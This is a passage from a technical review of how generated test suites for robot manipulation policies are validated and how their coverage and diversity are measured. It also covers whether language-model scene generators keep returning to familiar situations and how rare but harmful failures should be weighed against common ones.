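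None of these papers measures how much useful test content validation removes. GenSim's pass rates don't separate rejected tasks that were broken from those that were only too hard for the scripted robot. RoboPlayground reports how many tasks pass after repair, but not how much the repairs changed them. RoboLab doesn't report how many scenes were rejected.

Removing precarious scenes during validation could lower the measured failure rate by as much as impossible tests raise it. Suppose that one real kitchen scene in ten contains a precariously placed object, and that a policy fails in 60% of those scenes and 15% of the others. Its true failure rate in kitchens is 19.5%. If validation removes every precarious scene, the measured rate will be 15%, and the missed failures will include most of those that break crockery.

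Measuring the loss would not be hard. RoboLab's pipeline would only have to save the rejected scenes with their error messages. Someone could then look through 100 of them and count how many they might find in their own kitchen.

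## How coverage and diversity of a generated test suite are measured

Thirty scenes that pass validation for "put the mug on the plate" could be 30 quite different situations, or one breakfast table with the mug moved a few centimetres each time. Coverage is the share of a space of situations that the suite contains, so someone has to define that space before measuring it. Diversity is how much the scenes differ from one another, and it can be measured without defining a space. The argument over whether language models keep writing the same familiar scenes depends partly on which measure people use.

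### Distances between descriptions

The most common way to measure diversity in text starts from a written description of each scene. The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the text embeddings of these descriptions, over all pairs. For n scenes with embedding vectors e₁ to eₙ, it is usually

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

D is 0 if all the descriptions are identical, and it grows as they differ. But it measures differences between descriptions, which are not always differences between tables:

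- "A mug stands to the left of a plate."
- "A stoneware coffee cup rests beside a dinner dish, which is on its right."
- "A mug stands to the right of a plate."

The two descriptions with the mug on the left fit the same table, while the one with the mug "to the right" requires the arm to reach somewhere else. But an embedding model will probably place the two short descriptions closest together, because they differ by only one word. A generator can therefore raise the diversity score D by adding words like "rustic" and "sunlit" to its descriptions without moving any objects. Embedding images of the scenes avoids this problem but creates a similar one, because a new tablecloth may change the image more than moving the mug does.

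D, the mean pairwise distance, can also be higher for a repetitive suite than for a varied one. If a breakfast table and a workbench are at a distance of 1 from each other, a suite with 15 copies of each has a D of 225/435, or 0.52. A suite of 30 different scenes, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, has a D of 0.50.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure that handles repetition better. It works like this:

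1. Fill a table K with the similarity of every pair of scenes, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.
2. Divide every entry by n, the number of scenes.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this matrix. They add up to 1, and each large one corresponds roughly to a distinct group of scenes.
4. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy.

The Vendi score of a set of n items lies between 1 and n. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains it as an effective number, so a set with a score of 5 is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items.

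| Three scenes | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, one completely different | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
| Two with similarity 0.8, one completely different | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 2.35 |
| All completely different | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |

If similarity is 1 minus distance, the suite with 30 different scenes scores 10.2 and the suite with 15 breakfast tables and 15 workbenches scores 2.0, so the more varied suite scores higher, as it should.

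In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures on text. They distinguish variety (how many kinds of item a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). For each property, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that property increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three properties, and they recommend against using it.

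Their datasets had 10,000 items each, and a test suite is usually much smaller. They also found that results can change with the embedding model, so a better formula doesn't solve the problem of the stoneware cup. The Vendi score has the same problem if its similarities are computed from descriptions.

A more basic limitation is that diversity measures are calculated only from the scenes in the suite, so they can't identify missing variations. For example, thirty table scenes may differ greatly in crockery, food and furniture even though the mug is upright in all of them.

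### Coverage of listed factors

To find out what is missing, we need a list of what could have been there. Suppose we choose four factors for our task:

- the mug's position: the near left, near right, far left or far right quarter of the table
- distractors: none, two or five
- lighting: dim, normal or bright
- contact between mug and plate: apart, touching, or the mug tilted against the plate's rim

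This gives 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 values. The mug's position forms 12 pairs of values with each of the other three factors, and any two of those three factors form 9 pairs, so there are 36 + 27 = 63 pairs. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 full combinations.

A suite can have full coverage by one of these measures and poor coverage by another. In a suite of 30 scenes, four are enough to include all 13 values, and the other 26 could be copies of them. Even with no copies, the suite can include at most 30 of the 108 combinations, or 28%.

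| 30 scenes | Values covered | Pairs covered | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only four different scenes | 100% | as few as 33% | 4% |
| Drawn at random (average) | almost 100% | 95% | 24% |
| All different, chosen to include every pair | 100% | 100% | 28% |

A suite can "cover all positions, lighting conditions and contact types" with very little testing if coverage counts each value separately. Q-DIG's 97% coverage of its eight instruction styles is also a count of single values.

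Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and pairwise testing is a common compromise. They choose tests so that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test, and accept that most larger combinations never occur. They are betting that most faults need only one or two particular settings. Our example needs at least 12 scenes, because position and distractor count alone make 12 pairs, and 12 turn out to be enough:

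| Mug's position | No distractors | Two distractors | Five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | dim, apart | normal, tilted | bright, touching |
| Near right | normal, touching | bright, apart | dim, tilted |
| Far left | bright, tilted | dim, touching | normal, apart |
| Far right | dim, apart | normal, touching | bright, tilted |

These 12 scenes include all 63 pairs but only 11% of the combinations. A policy that fails only when the light is dim, there are five distractors and the mug touches the plate would pass all 12. Covering every pair still seems a sensible minimum for robot policies, because π0.5 did badly in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* when two changes were made mid-rollout, even though it could handle each one separately.

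We can also compute a Vendi score from these factors, defining the similarity of two scenes as the share of the four factors on which they match. Four scenes repeated equally often then score as low as 3.4, so the measure penalizes copies. But the 12 scenes in the table score 8.1, and all 108 combinations together score only 8.4, because scenes that match on three factors count as 75% similar. Measuring how many combinations a suite covers therefore requires counting them directly.

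Coverage measured against a list of variations misses any that nobody listed, such as a mug lying on its side. It also depends on how finely people divide continuous quantities. For example, one scene can count as covering the far left quarter of a table, even though the arm may fail only in that quarter's outermost corner.

### Conditions that change the task

*LogicEnvGen* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines logical diversity as the share of all variable-value conditions that appear in at least one generated environment. It counts only variables that determine how the task should proceed, each with a finite list of possible values. It leaves out factors such as lighting, which make a task harder without changing what the robot has to do.

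One LogicEnvGen example is a robot tidying a living room. A doll on the floor goes in the red box, any other toy goes in the white box, and a book goes on the sofa. The robot should clean a stain with wet wipes if there are any on the table, and otherwise with a mop. A language model writes these rules as small decision trees, one each for the toy, the book and the stain. The trees have 3, 2 and 2 paths, which combine into 12 possible situations, but three rooms can include all seven paths. LogicEnvGen looks for a small set like this and builds each room in a simulator.

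This measure also covers only single values, though from a carefully chosen list, so it can miss combinations. Three rooms can't include every pair of conditions, such as a doll with no book and a doll with no wipes. The list also comes from a language model. In a check on 25 tasks, three models identified the relevant conditions with 87% to 95% accuracy. Wang and colleagues measure coverage against reference trees that people had checked. A tester without such trees would have to use the model's own list, and any condition the model omitted would be missing from both the suite and the score.

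### Counting kinds of failure

Measures based on the policy's behaviour don't require a list. The tester runs the suite and counts the distinct types of failure, for example per thousand rollouts. Counting all failures would be easier but misleading, because some are nearly identical. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in a slight turn of a piece of luggage.

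Counting distinct failures requires a rule for when two failures are the same, and most of the available methods come from self-driving cars. *Dynasto* (2026) describes each collision by the two vehicles' relative positions and speeds just before impact, and treats two collisions as duplicates if their descriptions differ by less than a threshold. The threshold comes from about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets may still count as two failures. *SimFusion* (2026) groups failures with a clustering algorithm, with a minimum group size of 3 for one driving system and 6 for another, so a failure that occurs four times could count as a type for the first system but not the second. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists other methods, including variation in collision angles and in the distances between vehicles.

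For our robot, one could record the gripper's position relative to the mug, how far it was open and what it touched in the last second before the failure. The number of distinct failures would then depend on whether closing the gripper 1 cm to the left of the handle counts as a different failure from closing it 1 cm to the right.

The number of failure types found per thousand rollouts falls as testing goes on. If the first thousand rollouts reveal eight types and the next thousand reveal two new ones, the rate drops from 8 to 5 although the suite hasn't changed. The rates of two suites are therefore comparable only at the same number of rollouts.

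The bigger problem is that the number of distinct failure types depends on the policy as well as the suite. If a weak policy fails to lift the mug in 700 of 1,000 rollouts, it never gets the chance to tip the mug over on the plate in those rollouts, so the suite appears to contain few kinds of failure. A strong policy may grasp the mug and then fail in five different ways on the same suite.

The number of distinct failures a generator finds can change a lot with the settings of the system being tested. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) tested three generators that try to make a simulated car crash. When they lowered the car's target speed by 20% without changing the generator, the number of distinct collisions that ChatScene found rose from 199 to 289 per run. The share of its collisions that the car had room to avoid, which they use as a rough sign of a useful failure,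 rose from 24% to 79%.

### Does a higher score predict more distinct failures?

Measures that require no rollouts can help a tester choose between suites before running them, but only if the suites that score higher also reveal more distinct failures.

Ghazal and colleagues give one of the few direct comparisons. They describe each scenario by the positions and speed bands of the other two cars at each step, and define its novelty as its average difference from earlier scenarios. They also count the distinct descriptions among the scenarios that ended in a collision. The last column of the table is derived from their published figures.

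| Generator | Novelty | Scenarios ending in a collision | Distinct failures per run | Share of failures that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAFOT | 0.336 | 78% | 236 | 64% |
| ChatScene | 0.522 | 52% | 199 | 99% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 0.539 | 91% | 405 | 99% |

ChatScene and Teach-to-Crash have almost the same novelty, but ChatScene found half as many distinct failures. It also found fewer than PAFOT, a genetic search with much lower novelty. ChatScene caused fewer collisions, and nearly all of them were distinct by Ghazal and colleagues' own measure. This explains their results more simply than their suggestion that ChatScene's varied wording often compiles to similar behaviour, though that may also happen.

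The number of distinct failures is the number of scenes, times the chance that a scene causes a failure, times the share of failures that aren't repeats. Novelty tracked only the last factor, so a suite of 30 very different but easy tabletop scenes would score well on novelty without causing any failures.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021). They drew 60 subsets of test images at each of several fixed sizes, scored the diversity of each subset, and counted its faults by grouping similar misclassified images. Their best measure, geometric diversity, is the determinant of a similarity matrix like the one behind the Vendi score. In most of their tests, its rank correlation with the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. At a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse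 of two subsets would contain more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neuron coverage, which measures how much of the network a test set activates, mostly showed no significant correlation with the number of faults.

The relationship between coverage and fault detection is strongest in the LogicEnvGen results. The benchmark has 50 household tasks, each with one correct robot plan and three faulty ones. A generator's coverage is the share of paths in the reference trees that its environments include, and its detection rate is the share of the 150 faulty plans that fail in at least one valid environment. The table gives the results with the language model DeepSeek-v3.2.

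| Generator | Paths covered | Faulty plans detected |
|---|---|---|
| I-Design | 37.1% | 20.7% |
| Holodeck | 37.1% | 24.7% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Holodeck, given LogicEnvGen's situations | 87.9% | 79.3% |
| IFG, a prompting method for varied output | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| LogicEnvGen without decision trees | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| LogicEnvGen | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The number of environments explains some of this pattern. Holodeck and I-Design cover exactly 37.07% of the paths with every language model tested, which suggests that they built one environment per task. But more environments alone add little. When Wang and colleagues switched off the step that removes redundant environments, coverage stayed the same and detection rose from 92.7% to 94.0%, or two more plans out of 150.

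The faults also suit the measure unusually well. Each faulty plan is a correct plan with some nodes altered so that it fails in particular situations, and an environment that contains one of those situations exposes the fault. A learned policy has no such nodes, and it can fail because of a shadow or a slippery glaze that no decision tree includes. So I expect the relationship to be much weaker for a VLA.

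Broken tests also weaken the relationship between coverage and fault detection. On a second benchmark of mostly simpler tasks, Holodeck and I-Design each covered 92% of the paths, but Holodeck detected 73% of the faulty plans and I-Design 60%, probably because 79% of Holodeck's environments were valid, compared with 66% of I-Design's. Coverage should therefore be computed only on the valid tests.

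None of the manipulation studies described so far tests whether a diversity or coverage score predicts how many distinct failures a learned policy will show. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed generated environments for AI agents in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and also concluded that the evaluation of diversity remains under-researched.

The experiment would need only the 8,120 rollouts suggested earlier for RoboLab's generated tasks. One could draw 60 random subsets of 100 tasks, compute every measure for each subset, and see which measure best predicts the number of distinct failure types in it. Because all the tasks come from one generator, the experiment could not test situations that this generator never produces.

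## Do generators cluster around situations that are easy to imagine?

Critics worry that a language model, having been trained on text, will propose test scenes that people commonly write about, such as an upright mug beside a plate. People seldom mention that a mug's handle faces the wall or that a sugar bowl's lid is slightly ajar, yet these details can decide whether a grasp succeeds. If the critics are right, a generator could produce ten thousand breakfast scenes and miss most of the failures that happen in a real kitchen.

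The concern is that generators return to the same few kinds of situation, and that policies fail in the situations the generators leave out. Either claim can be true without the other. π0.5 fails in 72% of rollouts on RoboLab's handmade tasks, so even a very repetitive generator would find many failures in it. A current language model can almost certainly describe a mug lying on its side when asked for one, but a tester needs to know how often it includes one when asked only for a breakfast table.

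### Many objects, few goals

The most direct evidence of repetition comes from the 812 tasks that o1 wrote for RoboLab. Yang and colleagues found that, on average, 88% of a scene's movable objects appeared in at least one of its tasks, but the tasks used only 29% of the available success predicates. So the tasks involve most of the objects but require few different things to be done with them. Yang and colleagues call this a "conservative strategy".

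In 57 of the 59 scenes, o1 wrote 14 tasks. If a scene had 12 objects and each task named two of them at random, the 14 tasks would include about 92% of the objects, so 88% is close to chance. If the library had 20 predicates and each task used one at random, the tasks would use about half of them, so 29% is well below chance. Part of that gap may arise because some predicates don't fit some scenes, such as a predicate about containers on a table without one.

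The average also doesn't show whether all 59 scenes use the same few predicates or each scene uses a different few. Counting the distinct predicates across all 812 tasks would answer that. The same count for the 120 handmade tasks would show whether people use a wider range.

Some of the narrowness came from the prompts, in which people requested equal numbers of tasks in seven categories: colour, conjunction, counting, recognition, semantics, sorting and spatial relations. None of these covers stacking, turning objects over or using an object in a particular way. The handmade benchmark includes such tasks, labelled procedural, and all five policies tested had their lowest success rates on them. π0.5 succeeded in 21.8% of rollouts on procedural tasks, 23.8% on visual ones and 33.8% on relational ones. The gap between procedural and visual tasks is too small to mean much for π0.5, but the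 prompts still left out the kind of task on which the other four policies did worst.

The scene generator has a tighter limit. Its prompt offers four ways to place an object, but only placing it directly on the table includes an angle, which is a rotation about the vertical axis. In the sample reply, the mug is clustered around the bowl, so the language model doesn't decide which way the mug's handle points. The model also has no way to specify a mug on its side or a tilted lid, however easy these are to imagine.

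The prompt also tells the model to build each scene from one or two containers or supports, with objects inside, on top of, and around them, plus a few loose objects. A "tea time" scene and a "garage workstation" scene will contain different objects but tend to share this arrangement. Replacing o1 or GPT-4o with a much better model would not change that.

### What a crowd of authors adds

RoboPlayground addresses narrow benchmarks by having many people propose tasks and language models write the code. To support this approach, Wang and colleagues asked contributors to write up to 50 valid block tasks each, using the same interface and blocks. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings of the tasks.

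For most individual contributors, diversity rose quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off. When the team pooled ten tasks from each person, every added contributor raised diversity, though by a smaller amount each time, and the pool was more diverse than any one person's tasks. They conclude that a single contributor explores a limited part of the task space and that variety depends more on the number of contributors than on the number of tasks.

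That is plausible, but the measure would produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose a contributor draws tasks at random from an endless supply of ideas, and two tasks are on average a distance w apart. The mean distance over all pairs is then about w, whether there are three tasks or 50. If the calculation also counts each task's distance of zero from itself, the mean is about w(1 − 1/n) for n tasks. It rises quickly and then levels off, reaching 50% of w after two tasks, 90% after ten and 98% after 50. A plateau therefore doesn't show that a contributor has run out of ideas.

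Something similar applies to the pool. Let b be the average distance between tasks by two different people. With ten tasks from each of k people, a share 9/(10k − 1) of all pairs have the same author, so the expected diversity is

D = b − (b − w) × 9/(10k − 1).

If w is 0.40 and b is 0.50, D is 0.40 for one person, 0.45 for two, 0.48 for five and 0.49 for ten. Whenever b is larger than w, D rises with each added person, even if that person contributes nothing the others hadn't thought of.

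The study does support the finding that two tasks by different people differ more (b) than two tasks by the same person (w), so each person has habits. Some of the difference may be only in the wording. Counting distinct goals, such as towers, rows and sorted piles, would better show what each new person adds.

All the contributors in this study were people. The paper lists growth through "user- and model-authored instructions" among its contributions, but neither the study nor the appendix reports how diverse model-written tasks are. A single model's tasks might vary only as much as one person's, or as much as a crowd's, since millions of people wrote its training text. To find out, researchers could have a model write 50 tasks through the same interface and compare the average distance between them with w and b. If that distance were near w, a thousand tasks from one model would be about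 as varied as one person's, and a tester would get more variety by asking ten colleagues to write tasks for an afternoon.

### Changing what the robot has to do

RoboPlayground's policy tests give some support to the second claim, that policies fail on what generators leave out. Wang and colleagues ran six policies on 12 held-out tasks, which were modified versions of the ten block tasks the policies had trained on. Some modifications changed the wording or the relation between blocks, some changed how the scene looked, and four changed the actions the robot had to take.

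The fully fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in an average of 49% of rollouts on the eight tasks that kept the same sort of actions and 4% on the four that required different actions. A second policy, Dual, averaged about 50% and 5%. The table compares some of π0.5's results with those on the most similar training task.

| Training task | π0.5 | Modified task | What changed | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two blocks on a patch | 74% | Put them on a green patch | Appearance | 80% |
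| Put red to the left of yellow | 64% | Put yellow to the left of red | Instruction | 76% |
| Stack yellow on red | 62% | Unstack the blocks and restack them | Starting state and actions | 0% |
| Put two blocks on a patch | 74% | Stack the two blocks on the patch | Instruction and actions | 0% |

The averages slightly exaggerate the effect of new actions. Two of the four tasks that required new actions build on training tasks that involve stacking several blocks, and no policy succeeded in more than 22% of rollouts on those training tasks. Every policy also scored 0% on a task that changed only the colour of the blocks to be stacked, probably for the same reason. The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because the policy had learned the training versions well, but it is unclear whether their held-out tasks were feasible too.

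These results suggest that changing only colours and reversing left and right would miss the biggest drops. A generator that reuses a few reliable predicates risks producing such a suite. But stacking two blocks instead of placing them side by side is very easy to imagine, so the results support asking for more kinds of behaviour and provide little evidence about ajar lids and awkward handles.

### Lighthouses and rhymes

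Much more evidence of repetition comes from written text. This evidence is indirect, because a story request leaves nearly everything open, while a scene generator is given a theme, a catalogue and a target number of objects. But it shows what current models do when asked for the same kind of thing thousands of times.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five short prompts, such as "Write a story", and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". All four models wrote such stories. They chose small models to save money but saw the same behaviour in larger models from the same families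 and with more complex prompts.

The generated stories don't fit the assumption, behind the worry about robots, that models repeat what is common in text. "Lighthouse" makes up about 3,000 of every million words in the stories, compared with 5.5 in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.6 in fiction from the web. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent as in the novels. So a tester can't predict which situations a generator will miss by thinking about which ones people rarely describe. The generator might repeatedly produce an arrangement that is rare both in kitchens and in writing about kitchens, and leave out ordinary ones. The only way to find out is to generate a few thousand scenes and count how often each arrangement appears.

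For poems, the results are a little more encouraging. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated about 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller sample of published poems. Yet each model also produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, most of them so rarely that a reader of a few dozen poems would not see them.

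If scene generators behave like this, they can produce a mug on its side, but a tester may have to generate many scenes to see one. If a generator includes one in every 1,000 scenes on average, the chance of seeing at least one is 10% in 100 scenes, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. In a kitchen where one mug in 20 lies on its side, the robot would encounter one within a day or two.

### Where the sameness comes from

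Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, a phase called post-training. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of OLMo 3 for their 11 words and found them in only about 4% of the stories used in post-training, but the share rose from 3.0% in the first stage to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the third. They suspect that a small number of examples had a very large influence, possibly because the stages that reward preferred answers favoured inoffensive stories over the surrounding fan fiction and adult content. They leave testing this to later work.

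Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the sameness is already latent in the base model, before any post-training. They asked three base models to complete metaphors such as "Time is a ...". With a plain prompt, the answers varied, and one model's included rubber bands and worms. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of its answers, and the other two models called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

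In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 1,000 general examples, some of which contained metaphors. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect on the model's later answers about time, but adding one with an already popular comparison made that comparison much more common. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to pick it up. The researchers concluded that instruction training amplifies existing preferences and doesn't create them.

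The two accounts seem compatible. If a handful of copies can teach a model even an implausible metaphor, a few thousand post-training stories could plausibly teach it to favor lighthouses, particularly if the base model already leaned that way. Both teams also found that a word's frequency in the training text doesn't predict how often the model will use it.

The prompt also affects a model's answers, and this finding is more useful for building a scene generator. Fortier and colleagues gave a base model three example metaphors and asked for a new one. Nature-themed examples shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. Conventional examples made the answers more alike, and unusual examples made them moderately less alike. The paper also cites a study by Yun that found less diversity when models had to fill in structured templates. RoboLab's scene prompt has both features linked to less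 varied answers, since it requires a strict format and its one sample reply describes a very conventional table.

The last possible cause is the limited catalogue of objects, which is separate from the language model. RoboLab's catalogue has about 300 objects, taken from datasets made for estimating the position of objects in images, and the framework concentrates on rigid objects. A language model can't put a tea towel over the mug if the catalogue doesn't contain one. LADEV's catalogue is smaller, and RoboPlayground has only blocks.

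A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and generating, say, 1,000 scenes for each version. If a different language model produces the same skeleton, the prompt or the catalogue is probably responsible. If a new sample reply changes the scenes, the old reply was partly responsible. These tests don't require a robot policy, so they take far less work than a single large evaluation.

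### What might widen the range

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, is the easiest thing to try. It may not help much, because Fortier and colleagues still saw similar convergence with more permissive sampling settings. A higher temperature will also produce more invalid object names and implausible coordinates.

Another option is to ask for several answers at once, with a probability for each. Matthews and Hamilton mention having a model produce a range of outputs as the most recent practical remedy. In a scene generator, the prompt would ask for ten breakfast tables, from likely to unlikely, and a program would select some of the unlikely ones. This could work because the model has the first four tables in its context when it writes the fifth, whereas ten separate requests may each return the most likely table. GenSim's exploratory mode does something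 similar, though many of its tasks only recombine older ones. The probabilities deserve little trust, because a figure such as 2% for a mug on its side is the model's estimate and not a measurement from real kitchens. A tester could use them to rank the scenes, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail.

Personas are instructions such as "you are a nurse on a night shift" or "you have two small children". They are meant to imitate the differences that RoboPlayground found between human authors. The metaphor experiments suggest that such context shifts a model's answers, though possibly only from one narrow group to another. The nurse persona may produce a tray of medicine cups and the parent persona a row of plastic bowls, with every object upright and within easy reach. One could test personas by comparing distances within and between them, as with human authors, but using the simulator's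 record of object poses and contacts instead of the descriptions. Otherwise a persona could score well by changing the description while the physical scene stays the same.

Seeding from a list is the most dependable method for anything on the list. A program draws a combination such as "mug on its side, lid ajar, dim light", and the model builds a plausible scene around it. This guarantees that the combination appears, if the layout format can express it. What the list doesn't mention may stay as repetitive as before. For the poems, the researchers combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write the requests, giving 70,680 different prompts. The poems were about incarceration, romance and nature as requested, but they were still full of light. RoboLab's tasks show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 116 tasks in each of the seven requested categories but low predicate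 coverage overall.

The obvious next step for RoboLab is to seed the generator with predicates. For each scene, a program would take every predicate that could apply and ask for a task that uses it. This would almost guarantee higher coverage. The share of tasks whose code fully matches their instruction would probably fall below 76%, since the current tasks may score that high partly because they use the reliable predicates. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how many of the additional faulty tasks a reviewer can catch.

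Removing near-duplicates takes advantage of the long tail of rare scenes. Suppose 90% of a generator's scenes fall into ten equally common kinds, and the other 10% are spread over 100 rare kinds that each appear once in 1,000 scenes. Suppose also that a tester runs ten rollouts per scene.

| Method | Scenes generated | Kinds of scene tested | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every scene | 100 | about 20 | 1,000 |
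| Keep one scene of each kind | 1,000 | about 73 | about 730 |
| Keep one scene of each kind | 3,000 | about 105 | about 1,050 |

For about the same number of rollouts, the last method tests five times as many kinds of scene as the first. It requires 30 times as many scenes from the language model, but this is usually worthwhile because writing a scene takes much less computing than ten rollouts with physics and rendered images. The program that removes duplicates needs a rule for which differences matter, or it will discard the table with the handle turned away as a copy of the one with the handle in front. It should also record how many scenes of each kind it discards, because the tester needs those counts to calculate how often the policy fails on the generator's ordinary output. The method can't test a kind of scene that the generator never produces.

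The poems give some support for mixing models. Matthews and Hamilton compared poems on the same topic and in the same form, and found that poems from a single model shared more words than poems from randomly mixed models. Some habits belong to one model family. The Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. In an equal mix of one Gemma model and four others, it would appear in at most 12%. But "light" would still appear in more than 40%, because every model overuses it. The stories had the same problem with their 11 words. So a tester who combines three models will dilute the quirks of each but keep the habits they share, which may well include generating tidy tables.

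Better sample replies are probably the easiest improvement. A developer could photograph 50 real kitchen tables, describe each one in the generator's format, and include a few at random in each prompt. This would likely also reveal objects that the format can't describe, such as a lid or a tea towel.

### What a comparison with real failures would have to show

To find out whether a generator misses the failures that robots actually have, someone has to compare its scenes with situations from another source, such as the failure logs of robots in use or the notes of experienced human testers. The tests of text and the coverage figures don't measure this, and none of the scene generators described so far comes with such a comparison. Watts and Cui's questionnaire shows that one is possible for instructions.

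For scenes, the researchers would first sort the logged failures into kinds, such as "handle out of reach" or "object leaning on another", without looking at the generator's output. The generator would get its usual theme and catalogue but not the logs. It would write only as many scenes as a tester could realistically run, since producing a sideways mug once in 100,000 scenes wouldn't help testers. Someone who doesn't know where each scene came from would then decide which kinds it contains. Comparing the generator with human testers given the same number of hours, and with a random sweep given the same number of rollouts, would show whether it does better or worse.

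Suppose the logs contain 50 kinds of failure and the generated scenes include 20 of them. The generator's coverage is then 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%, which is precise enough to tell a good generator from a poor one. Critics expect the 30 missing kinds to mostly involve details that people rarely write down, and the coverage figure doesn't test that. If most of them instead involve towels, cables and other objects that the catalogue lacks, the developers should buy more 3D models and worry less about whether the language model can come up with unusual scenes.

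The logs are incomplete too. They contain only situations that the robot met and someone recorded. Capture–recapture, a method from wildlife biology, can give a rough estimate of how much both sources miss. Suppose the logs contain 40 kinds of failure, the generator finds 30, and 12 are in both. The generator found 12 of the 40 logged kinds, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all kinds, its 30 kinds imply a total of about 100, of which about 42 are in neither source. This assumes that the two sources are independent, which they probably aren't. If the logs and the generator both favor obvious failures, the overlap will be too large and the true total will be higher than 100.

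## Realistic or novel scenes: which simulated failures matter?

Researchers can use a failure log to find situations a generator missed, but not to decide what to do about a failure that has happened only in a simulator. Suppose the table is again tiled with photographs of mugs, this time under ordinary light, and the robot closes its gripper on a photograph, then does so again in 18 of 20 reruns. The test is valid and the policy is at fault, but researchers would still disagree about whether the failure matters.

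Some hold that a simulated failure matters only if the scene could occur in use and its images are realistic enough for the policy. Any policy fails if the scenes are strange enough, so a developer learns little from such a failure. A policy trained on real camera images may also fail only because rendered images differ from them. A tester can physically set up a scene that resembles a real kitchen and check whether the policy fails there too, but this gets harder as scenes get stranger.

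Others value strange scenes because they reveal weaknesses that ordinary scenes will trigger later. A robot that grasps at a photograph may be recognising mugs by their outline and ignoring depth. It could make the same mistake with a mug printed on a cereal box, but only on some mornings and from some angles, so a tester might need hundreds of ordinary rollouts to notice. The tiled table triggers the mistake almost every time. Odd scenes can also be common as a group even if each kind is rare. If there are 1,000 kinds and each turns up once in 10,000 tasks, the robot meets one of them in about every tenth task.

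The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A scene can be unusual but look real, like a well-rendered mug lying on its side, or ordinary but look fake, like a tidy breakfast table with plastic-looking crockery. Nobody gains from poor rendering, so the real disagreement is about how much weight to give unlikely situations, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### How often and how badly

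A robot that puts mugs of coffee on plates might have two weaknesses. In dim evening light, which occurs in one task out of 20, it fails 10 percentage points more often than usual. When somebody's hand is resting on the plate, which happens once in 10,000 tasks, it always fails. Dim light causes 1/20 × 0.10 = 0.005 failures per task, and the hand causes 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001. A developer who cares only about the success rate should fix the dim-light weakness first, because it causes fifty times as many failures.

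But if the robot fails in dim light, somebody has to move the mug, whereas if it puts hot coffee down on someone's hand, it may burn them. The costs in this table are invented.

| Situation | Extra failures per task | Cost of one failure | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 0.005 | $0.20 | $0.001 |
| Hand on the plate | 0.0001 | $500 | $0.05 |

The hand now accounts for fifty times as much harm as the light. The rarer failure ranks above the common one once it is more than fifty times as harmful, and a burn is easily that much worse than a misplaced mug.

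The frequencies are the least reliable part of this estimate, because developers rarely know them to within a factor of ten. If a hand rests on the plate once in a million tasks instead of once in 10,000, the resulting cost per task falls to $0.0005, half that of dim light. A ranking by cost is therefore reliable only when the gaps are large, and for injuries most people would rather fix too much than too little.

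The two weaknesses also need different tests. A sampler that imitated real kitchens perfectly would need about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of including the hand even once, so a tester has to add it deliberately. The sampler would include dim light without any intervention, but a tester needs about 200 rollouts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. A search for the scenes with the highest failure rates would keep the hand and discard the dim light, regardless of how much harm each causes. It makes sense to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

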